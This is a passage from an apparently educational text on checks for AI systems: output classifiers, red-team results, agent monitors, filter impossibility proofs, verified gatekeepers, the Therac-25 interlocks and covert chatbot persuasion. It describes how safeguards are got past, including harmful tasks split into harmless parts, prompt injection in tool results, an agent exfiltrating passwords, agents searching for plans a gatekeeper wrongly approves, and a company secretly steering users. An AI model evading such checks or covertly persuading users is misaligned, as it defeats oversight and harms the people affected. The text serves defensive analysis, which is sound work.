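The runtime can compare a payment request with a supplier list because the request has a fixed form. But much of what a model produces is ordinary text, such as a chatbot's answer or the invoice agent's report to the finance director, and no list could contain every acceptable report. Developers therefore use output classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely a text is to break a rule and block it if the estimate is too high. These classifiers are usually language models too, often smaller than the ones they check.

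### How a classifier scores a reply

A classifier may receive the reply alone, the reply with the user's request, or the whole conversation. A classifier that receives only the reply can't determine whether an answer like "Yes, you can take both together" is good or dangerous advice, because that depends on which medicines the user asked about.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores the conversation while the model is still writing. The first stage, a linear probe, uses numbers that the model has already computed. If ψₜ is the list of numbers inside the model at text fragment t, the probe calculates

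pₜ = σ(w·ψₜ + c)

Training sets the weights w and the constant c, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The system averages the raw scores over recent fragments, so one odd word doesn't stop a reply. If the average is high enough, a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 with extra training for the task, also scores the exchange. The final score is 55% the probe's score and 45% the classifier's, and if it exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the rest of the reply.

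The probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that on a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each fragment, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent only about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as with the invoice payments. If helping with a weapon is 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the system should block any text with more than a 1 in 10,001 chance of being harmful. In practice that ratio is a guess, and a classifier's scores aren't exact probabilities. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

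Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that a classifier blocks so that it is more likely to catch harmful ones. The company made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models. It says it also chose a larger margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at cyber tasks. This is reasonable, since a more capable model can do more damage when the classifier misses a harmful request.

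A wide margin can inconvenience many people. When the biology classifier for Fable 5 flagged a question, the system switched the user to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these switches by about 85% in testing, and said users would notice the difference when asking about everyday matters such as interpreting lab results. Most of the earlier switches were probably unnecessary, unless the new version also misses more harmful requests.

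### Error rates and computing cost

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about allowed and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these first classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. But with them, the model needed 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests.

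Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs by inviting people to attack them. Each participant looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. Language models graded the answers against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. An attack was "high-risk" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. The first row of the table is Anthropic's later version of the 2025 design.

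| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

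The last design adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, far less than the earlier designs. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also helped, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The evidence that the last design is the hardest to defeat is weaker. Testers made one high-risk attack in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the first design. But with only one success, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand if the attempts are treated as independent, and that range includes the rates of all the other designs. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design without finding a strategy that worked on all eight questions. Paid testing of the third design also found no such strategy, but experts working outside that programme later found some, with substantial effort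 and automated tools.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for some users. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. A research chemist might be refused every day, even though most people rarely would be. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the mistakes came partly from limited knowledge of chemistry.

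These figures apply only to traffic that passes through the classifier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models had no bioweapon classifier for 11 months, a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. A better classifier would not have helped, because the failure was one of complete mediation.

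### Text that is itself the harm

Some text does harm as soon as someone receives it. A threat frightens the person who reads it, and a password stops being secret when it reaches a stranger. In these cases the output itself causes the harm, so it is the right place for a check.

A password in a reply is easier to detect than a threat. The company has a list of its passwords, so a program can compare each reply with the list without interpreting it. Recognizing a threat requires interpretation because the same sentence could be dialogue in a thriller, but the conversation usually contains enough information to tell the difference.

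A classifier that stops a reply partway through may work well against long instructions, because the first half may be of little use, but a password is short enough to appear on the screen before the classifier's score rises enough to stop the reply. The operator therefore has to hold the text back until the check finishes, which slows the reply. An agent can also send a password out in a tool call, so checking only its replies is not enough.

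A false report also has its effect through the model's output, but a classifier can check a sentence like "all 100 pumps arrived" only against the goods receipt, not against what is actually in the warehouse.

### Text that depends on its reader

An explanation of how a toxic gas forms can help a factory prevent an accident or help somebody cause one. The text is the same in both cases, so no classifier that receives only the text can allow the first use and block the second. Another example is the phishing email Narayanan and Kapoor described, which looks like normal office mail.

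One reason to score the whole exchange is that the user's request sometimes reveals its purpose. In Anthropic's tests, replacing separate classifiers with one for the whole exchange cut the rate of high-risk attacks by about half. But the request doesn't always reveal the purpose, because a careful criminal can word a question exactly as an honest engineer would.

The missing information has to come from outside the conversation. Anthropic uses access controls alongside its classifiers, so a user's identity can affect what they may do. For example, a company could verify that a customer works at a vaccine laboratory and apply a narrower filter to their requests. This helps the honest specialists whom a cautious threshold hurts most, but verification doesn't prove what a particular specialist will do with an answer.

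### Harm assembled from harmless parts

A classifier can also be right about every text it checks and still fail to prevent the harm. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a filter as a function f that passes a text x if it belongs to a set P of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with another permitted text, such as a refusal. This guarantees that every reply belongs to P. But a person may combine several replies e₁, …, eₙ according to some structure S, and the result

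S(e₁, …, eₙ)

may lie outside P.

Suppose a company's assistant must not reveal a planned merger. It tells one employee that the finance team is preparing a large payment in May, another that the lawyers are studying a certain competitor, and a third that the two chief executives have met. Each answer may be acceptable by itself, but somebody who has all three can guess that a merger is planned.

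Glukhov and colleagues point out that this danger is limited because the person must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. A model that will write any letter of the alphabet has, in a sense, supplied the pieces of every forbidden text, but only someone who already knew the text could put the letters in order. The danger is greatest when the pieces are hard to produce and easy to combine. A tool that receives the model's outputs can also combine them without a person.

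In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested three guard models (classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe) on the separate parts of harmful tasks. The guard models labelled about 97% of the parts as harmless. The benchmark's designers intended each part to be harmless on its own, so a more accurate classifier with the same input might label even more of them as harmless.

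Giving the check a longer history is a more promising remedy. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also found that detectors that judge one prompt at a time miss harm spread over many, and that defences that follow a user's series of requests show promise. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared a monitor that received only the agent's current message with one that received the whole conversation. For harm split into parts, the first monitor gave a random harmful run a higher score than a random harmless one 90% of the time, and the second did so 96% of the time, where 50% is chance. When the monitors were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless runs, the first caught 78% of the harmful runs and the second 96%.

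Giving the monitor more text didn't help with every threat. In another part of the benchmark, a tool's result contained a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent obeyed in some runs and refused in others. The whole-conversation monitor scored 52%, barely better than chance, because it was judging whether the conversation contained something harmful, and the malicious instruction was there whether or not the agent obeyed it. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor the same conversation but asked it to rate only the agent's current action. It scored over 98% on the hidden instructions and 95% on the divided tasks.

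These monitors still reacted to alarming words. With most of the models tested, the monitors that rated actions flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused to take the first harmful action. One model, Gemma 4, generated all the agents' messages and the simulated tools' replies, so real conversations might give different results. The benchmark also doesn't test attackers who adapt to the monitor.

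A provider can build a longer history only from requests that it can connect to the same person, and keeping those requests for longer gives it more private information to protect.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of every output. Their first argument concerns models that write programs. Rice's theorem shows that no filter can block exactly the programs that would behave in a forbidden way. The theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory, and they accept that it doesn't strictly cover real computers. But they argue that checking what a program does is also hard in practice, citing the long struggle to detect computer viruses. A filter can still refuse any program it can't analyse, as Linux does with eBPF.

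Glukhov and colleagues' second argument does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that a text's meaning depends on what its reader knows. Suppose a filter must judge a text by what the reader could recover from it but has no information about the reader's knowledge, and the model can follow any instruction about how to write its answer. They prove that the filter can then be consistent only if it permits every text or none.

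This proof considers every possible reader, including those who would find a hidden meaning in harmless text such as a weather forecast. A filter that accepts some mistakes doesn't have to account for every reader. The proof also covers only filters that judge the output alone. Anthropic's exchange classifiers also use the request, which can show how the user intends to interpret the reply. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this proof doesn't cover such methods, though their other arguments do.

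Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a different weakness, a filter with less computing power than the model it guards. Their main theorem is about filters on prompts. It says that for some models, harmful prompts exist that no much faster filter can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. If solving one takes time t, the theorem concerns the case

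filter's time ≪ t ≤ model's time

The filter must also let most innocent prompts through, since one that blocked everything would be safe but useless.

The assumption about speed is realistic. Companies want filters that use little compute, and Anthropic guards Sonnet 4.5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5 and a probe that uses even less. The assumption about the model is much less realistic, because Ball and colleagues construct a special model for the proof and admit that its behaviour is contrived. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the models on sale today have such prompts. The theorem matters more to a company that installs a model from a developer it distrusts, because that developer could have built the model to behave this way.

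A further theorem by Ball and colleagues covers output filters. They construct a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the model's harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They say the result is relevant only where harm is hard to judge from the text. One of their examples is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company drop certain kinds of client. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter for leaked passwords, which are easy to recognise.

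Both theorems assume that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings, so they don't directly apply to Anthropic's probe, which does. They also don't show that such access is enough. A probe learns from examples, and a model built to deceive might not resemble them.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters and that a system's intelligence and judgement must go together. Their theorems support a narrower claim, that no method of external filtering works for every possible model. Filters could still work well on particular models and particular kinds of harm, and Anthropic's measurements are evidence that some do.

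### Checking each tool call or only the final reply

A chatbot's reply is usually the only output that matters. An agent may make dozens of tool calls before it replies, so the designer has to decide when to run the classifier.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues for a single check just before the final reply. The laboratory's guardrail collects the agent's tool calls, their results and the draft reply, then evaluates them together, so it can detect a pattern that no single step reveals. The paper argues that checking after every call would make long tasks too slow. It adds that agent frameworks let developers insert checks at different points, but that the common ones all have a suitable point before the reply.

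On one benchmark, the larger of two AgentDoG guardrails reportedly took about 0.29 seconds to begin its answer and 0.021 seconds to write each of about 409 tokens, or nearly 9 seconds per judgement. At that speed, checking every call in a task with 40 tool calls would add about six minutes. A check that wrongly stopped 1% of harmless calls would also interrupt about a third of harmless 40-call tasks.

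The laboratory compared its guardrails with two existing ones on an agent running in OpenClaw. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent delivering an unsafe reply.

| Benchmark | Runs | No guardrail | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG, small | AgentDoG, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 16 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AgentHazard | 260 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 76 | 70 |
| CIK-Bench | 35 | 33 | 32 | 14 | 30 | 15 |

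The larger AgentDoG guardrail did best on the first two benchmarks and came within one run of Llama Guard 3 on the third. It still let through 70 of the 109 unsafe replies on AgentHazard. The comparison counts only unsafe replies that got through, so a guardrail that blocked every reply would have scored perfectly.

The AgentHazard cases involve replies that reveal hidden instructions or system information. The reply itself is the harm, so a check just before it is well placed. The laboratory kept only cases where it judged that blocking the reply could still prevent the harm. It left out many of the original CIK-Bench attacks because the agent's actions had already done the damage before the reply.

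The ClawSafety cases are more doubtful. They involve financial operations, and a run counts as unsafe if the final reply indicates that the agent has completed a harmful one. Blocking that reply improves the score whether or not the money has already moved. It could also make matters worse, because the reply may be the user's first notice of the payment. AgentDoG's operators could still find the event, but they would have to check its monitoring dashboard.

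In one of Pramod and colleagues' examples, an agent drafts an email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a warning at message 71 is too late. Pramod and colleagues count a first warning as well timed if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the point where it completes the goal. For divided tasks, monitors that rated actions gave a well-timed first warning in only 33% to 50% of harmful runs. Most of the other warnings came too early, often during harmless preparation, so checking every step doesn't ensure that the monitor stops the right one.

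Koch considers an action a good candidate for a check beforehand if the necessary facts are available in time, the rule is definite, and a mistake would be hard to undo. Koch also cites tests of ToolSafe, which checks each step. In those tests, harmful tool calls under attack fell by 65% on average and agents completed about 10% more of their harmless tasks, so checking during a task doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

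The laboratory accepts that its guardrail can't prevent harm that has already occurred, and recommends adding checks on selected tool calls, limits on permissions, and human approval for the riskiest actions. Checking only selected calls also answers most of the laboratory's own objection about delay. If the invoice agent makes 40 calls and only two of them pay somebody or send a message, checking those two would take about 18 seconds instead of six minutes. The designer has to choose the calls carefully, because even a web search sends another company the search terms, which could include a supplier's confidential price.

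## Checks at the point where an action takes effect

A filter on an agent's output can examine only text, but a check closer to where the action takes effect can often use the facts directly. The bank has the account's balance and history, warehouse staff can count the pumps, and a radiation machine can carry a sensor that measures the dose. In Jackson's terms, a check there can measure some of what a check in software has to assume about the environment.

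The party that can stop an action often can't measure the fact that the check depends on. For example, a bank can stop a payment for pumps but can't count the pumps, which are in a warehouse whose staff can't stop the payment. A check is much stronger when one device can both measure the relevant fact and stop the action.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating tumours, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

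The machine treated shallow tissue by aiming a beam of electrons at the patient. For deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a cone-shaped filter. The filter evened out the X-rays but absorbed much of their energy, so this mode needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as the electron treatment did.

A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. Its electron position held magnets that spread the beam to a safe concentration, and its X-ray position held the target and the filter. In a third position, a mirror and a lamp helped the operator to line up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. A beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position could kill, so the machine had to obey a simple rule:

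X-ray current ⇒ target and filter in the beam

An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. It also had mechanical interlocks, which block an operation unless some condition holds. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹ without justifying the number.

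The best-understood accident happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, although the patient needed electrons.
2. The software loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
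4. One part of the program used the corrected entry and put the turntable in the electron position.
5. Another part looked for corrections only early in the eight seconds, so it kept the X-ray settings.
6. The screen showed the corrected entry and "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam.

This resembles the flaw that Watson found in system-call wrappers, because two parts of a program acted on different versions of the same entry. The software did not compare the beam settings with the turntable's position.

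The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals didn't explain. It also showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second burst hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him from outside the shielded room because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Simulations later put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. The patient died of complications five months later.

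The machine had dose sensors, but the beam was so intense that it saturated them, and they gave a low reading. Placing the sensors at the point of effect didn't help, because they couldn't measure the high doses they were needed to detect.

A typical single treatment was about 200 rads. The table shows how long AECL took to find the cause.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's first response |
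|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | The fault the clinic's physicist suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | A switch on the turntable had probably failed |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | The machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | An overdose was impossible, and the clinic might have an electrical fault |
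| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in a reconstruction | AECL reproduced the software fault with the clinic's help |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | AECL found a different software fault |

Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler clinic, found the first fault by working with the operator until they could produce the error message at will. AECL's engineers had failed to reproduce the message because they typed too slowly.

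The second fault was unrelated to the first. While the machine was being prepared, the software repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter wasn't zero. The counter could hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. In January 1987 an operator in Yakima gave a command at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the mirror position.

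### The same bug with an interlock

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the bug that killed patients in Tyler, Texas, because it shared some software with the Therac-25. He had noticed that fuses and circuit breakers on the university's Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students used it, sometimes three times a week. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Some of these corrections triggered the same bug, but the machine's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

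This is unusually direct evidence for an interlock, since the two machines had the same fault but different hardware around it. The interlock also worked before anyone had found the bug. It compared physical conditions inside the machine, so its designers didn't have to anticipate that an operator might type fast enough to trigger the fault. The last overdose in Yakima had a different cause, but according to an AECL manager, the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented it too. AECL hadn't yet installed them.

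Canadian regulators asked for an independent check on the turntable's position in November 1985, before four of the six accidents. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded in February 1987 that the turntable needed a hardware interlock. AECL's final plan included one, along with a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single overly strong pulse.

Hardware is the right layer for checking a property like this because the property is physical. A device in the machine can measure the turntable's position and cut the current, whether the dangerous command came from a bug, a tired operator or an AI agent. A chip that runs an agent is also hardware, but it may be thousands of miles from the patient and has no access to the turntable.

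The interlock still covers only what it measures. It would allow a correct dose to the wrong patient. It can prevent an overdose by turning the beam off, but it can't make the machine deliver enough radiation. Some users complained of doses 10% to 30% too low, and turning the beam off would have lowered those doses further.

An interlock also has to remain independent of the software. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in the retrospective *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. One bug could then both start the beam and disable the device that should stop it.

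### DNA synthesis

A DNA synthesiser also turns an instruction into a physical object, but it can't measure the source of danger, which is the product's biological function (what it would do in a living body). Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences linked to known proteins of concern. The software has the complete sequence, but different sequences can have the same function.

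*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that existing screening tools couldn't reliably detect AI-redesigned sequences. An update greatly improved detection of those more likely to keep their natural function. A small fraction still went undetected, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

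The update made sequence a better guide to function for proteins already on the list. According to an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, a harder problem is predicting whether a protein that nobody has made yet would be dangerous. The observation limit applies again here, because if the software cannot distinguish a harmful new protein from a useful one, it has to treat both orders alike.

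Screening is still worth doing because the company can refuse an order before the DNA exists. But unlike the Therac-20's circuits, which could use a measurement, a DNA company has to rely on a prediction, and biologists are still learning how accurate that prediction is.

### Actions that nobody can undo

In the careful file transfer, the check could come last because a failed attempt left the original file intact for a retry. Operators of the Therac-25 also retried. In Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed "P" to try again. The operator did this four times, and the "no dose" reading was wrong each time.

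Retrying is safe if a failed attempt has no lasting effect and the report of failure is true. In Hamilton neither condition held. The software allowed five restarts with a single key before it required a full reset, which encouraged retrying. Canadian regulators asked AECL to require a reset after any fault in the dose rate. AECL instead cut the number of restarts from five to three, and made the full change only in its final plan.

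A bank can make payment retries safer by giving each order a unique number and ignoring a second order with the same number. An agent that gets an unclear reply, as in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, can then resend the order without paying twice, though this doesn't help if the first payment went to a thief.

A check on an irreversible action also has to be fast enough. The Therac-25 originally shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The overdose in Tyler took less than one second. A circuit that reacts to the first strong pulse limits the damage to that pulse. An interlock on the turntable prevents that pulse as well.

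If an action can wait, a delay may let missing facts arrive. Suppose that a share p of payments is bad, each bad payment costs L, and a hold of length T brings the problem to light in time with probability q(T). If holding one payment costs d(T), the hold is worthwhile when

p · q(T) · L > d(T)

For payments of $20,000, of which 0.5% are bad, a two-day hold that exposes half of the bad ones saves an average of $50 per payment. The hold is therefore worthwhile if the delay costs the company less than $50 per payment. If nobody investigates during the two days, the hold will expose almost no bad payments. A thief who knows how long the hold lasts can also try to keep the real supplier from noticing until it ends.

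Staged commitment divides an action into steps and leaves the irreversible one until last. An editing monitor could enforce more rules by holding actions back, but it failed when the supplier would ship only after payment. Escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the money, solves this problem:

1. The agent sends the money to the third party, and the company can no longer withdraw it freely.
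2. The supplier ships the pumps, because the money is certain to be there.
3. The company inspects the pumps and confirms that they work.
4. The third party pays the supplier.

Before step 4, an error wastes time and perhaps shipping fees, but the money is still recoverable. The arrangement depends on an honest inspection and a third party that both sides trust. Many software projects similarly require a person to approve new code before it becomes part of the product. A reviewer stopped an AI agent this way in 2026.

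*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for checking in stages: the facts about a single task become available at different times. In its example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if anyone needs it, and not disturb people who are resting. Before the robot moves, a check can compare its plan with the instructions and the rules. Only current sensor data can show that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, or that the corridor to Room 12 is so dim that the robot should slow down. Keeping the moving robot within safe limits requires a check that runs continuously.

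The design also limits how long the robot may run before the next checkpoint. If the surroundings become less predictable, the system can shorten that time or permit fewer actions, so that less happens between checks.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that every safe agent needs at least these three stages. This is persuasive for a robot with motors, but less so for an agent that only pays invoices, because it has no movement to control. Their point about timing is more useful. Even a better check on the plan could not have discovered that Room 15 was closed if nobody knew this when the check ran.

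### Predicting effects before they happen

Some actions can't be delayed or split into parts. For these, a check at an earlier layer could try to predict the effect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that would do this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a numerical bound, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

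A check built from these components is often called a gatekeeper. It might handle a proposed action as follows:

1. The AI proposes an action, and the gatekeeper holds it.
2. The world model gives the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
3. The specification separates the acceptable outcomes from the harmful ones.
4. The verifier calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm.
5. The gatekeeper releases the action only if this bound is below a limit that people have set in advance.

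Since nobody is sure which world model is right, the calculation can include several. In a cautious version, the gatekeeper allows action a in state s only if

P_M(harm | s, a) ≤ ε for every plausible model M

where ε is the highest acceptable risk.

Containment verification covers only the requests that leave the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a proof can relate an AI's inputs only to its outputs, not to the outcomes people usually care about.

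In the invoice case, the world model would have to include the clerk who signs for deliveries. Suppose audits have found 1 in 500 receipts to be false. The model then estimates a 0.2% risk that a payment buys nothing. If the limit is 0.1%, the gatekeeper blocks every payment until the company improves its evidence. This is safer than a fixed rule such as "pay only if the database contains a receipt", which treats every receipt as true. But the estimate relies on past audits, and a supplier who bribes the clerk can raise the rate of false receipts.

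The usual objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies.

Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In a simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

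With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of completing a task without error is 98% for 20 steps but only 37% for 1,000. An accurate guarantee for a long task can therefore be too weak to use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, so that each guarantee covers fewer steps. Somebody still has to estimate the error rate, which is hard for kinds of error that nobody has yet encountered.

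Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is the weakest of their replies, because causing harm can take much less knowledge than ruling it out. A person can start a fire without being able to predict where it will spread. The AI's own understanding may also be in a form that people can't inspect. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret, so they propose to list the things people might do, without predicting which they will choose, and to require that the AI's action be safe in every case. This approach is sound, but with a long enough list, few useful actions would pass.

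The third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and outside experts can dispute them. This is true, and AECL's safety analysis shows why it is useful. AECL stated in writing that the analysis excluded programming errors, so a critical reader could have objected in 1983, but stating an assumption clearly does not make it true.

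A capable agent makes errors in the model more dangerous, because it may search for plans that the gatekeeper approves. Suppose the model wrongly rates 5% of harmful plans as safe. If the errors are independent, an agent that proposes ten harmful plans has about a 40% chance of getting at least one approved, and with 100 plans the chance is over 99%. The gatekeeper would need to limit the number of attempts or treat repeated refusals as a warning.

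A model's average accuracy is also a poor measure of this risk, because a model that is usually right can still miss a rare, serious event. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the system to monitor for signs that its world model is wrong and, if it finds any, switch to a trustworthy backup. Shutting down isn't always enough. For example, a self-driving car whose controller stops in traffic needs a second system to bring it safely to the roadside.

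The proposal is most convincing in narrow settings. Engineers already write models by hand for some aircraft controllers, where they know or control the operating conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues list building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens among the tasks that need no complex specification. They also describe a more ambitious system that would estimate whether a given sequence could be used to harm people. The synthesiser can work from a list, but the more ambitious system needs a model of how molecules relate to disease, knowledge that today's screening lacks.

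Dalrymple directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the British research agency that also commissioned the work on guaranteed chips. The original plan, from early 2024, aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that general AI models had advanced faster than expected, so it would stop investing in specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools and instead develop the tools themselves more broadly. The programme has £59 million and now aims, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls.

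AI progress has helped the three components unequally. Language models can now write many of the proofs that a verifier needs, as they did for Moon and Varshney, and a proof checker can immediately confirm that such a proof is valid. No program can confirm in the same way that a world model matches the world, so people still need experiments and measurements to check that.

### Effects with no single point

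Some effects don't pass through a ledger or a machine that could stop them. Suppose a company secretly instructs its chatbot to promote a policy. The chatbot slightly changes the opinions of many people, though each reply may be accurate and harmless when read alone. The action takes effect on the users, but they can't compare the replies they got with the ones they would have got without the instruction.

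Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this works. They built a chatbot with the features of popular commercial ones. The participants, 3,160 registered voters from three US states, used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The others had an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

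| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

Covert persuasion was weak partly because it seldom occurred. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Even among people who did receive the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark in a discussion of something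 else is a poor argument.

The result doesn't show that AI is bad at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. The people in those experiments had agreed to the conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) contrasts strong results in studies with a lack of evidence that AI persuasion is working outside them.

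A determined company might change more people's opinions than the experiment did, because Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instruction mild and didn't train the model to persuade. But they also chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions and paid participants to keep using the chatbot, so a company might have less effect without those conditions. Even a very small effect could matter across many users. If the one-point estimate is right, the same instruction would change the position of about 100,000 people in a group of ten million.

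No check on a single reply could reliably detect covert persuasion, because whether a chatbot is biased depends on its replies to many people and on what it would have said under other instructions. The absence of covert persuasion is therefore a hyperproperty in Clarkson and Schneider's sense. Moon and Varshney exclude manipulation from their guarantee for a related reason, and suggest that it needs methods that examine the full range of a model's likely outputs.

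An outside audit is one such method. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors could regularly send it the same prompts and check whether its replies become more political. At the rate in the experiment, 100 ordinary conversations would have about a 97% chance of including at least one mention of basic income. A single mention would not prove covert persuasion, but auditors could compare how often the chatbot mentions basic income, and which side it takes, with earlier versions or other chatbots.

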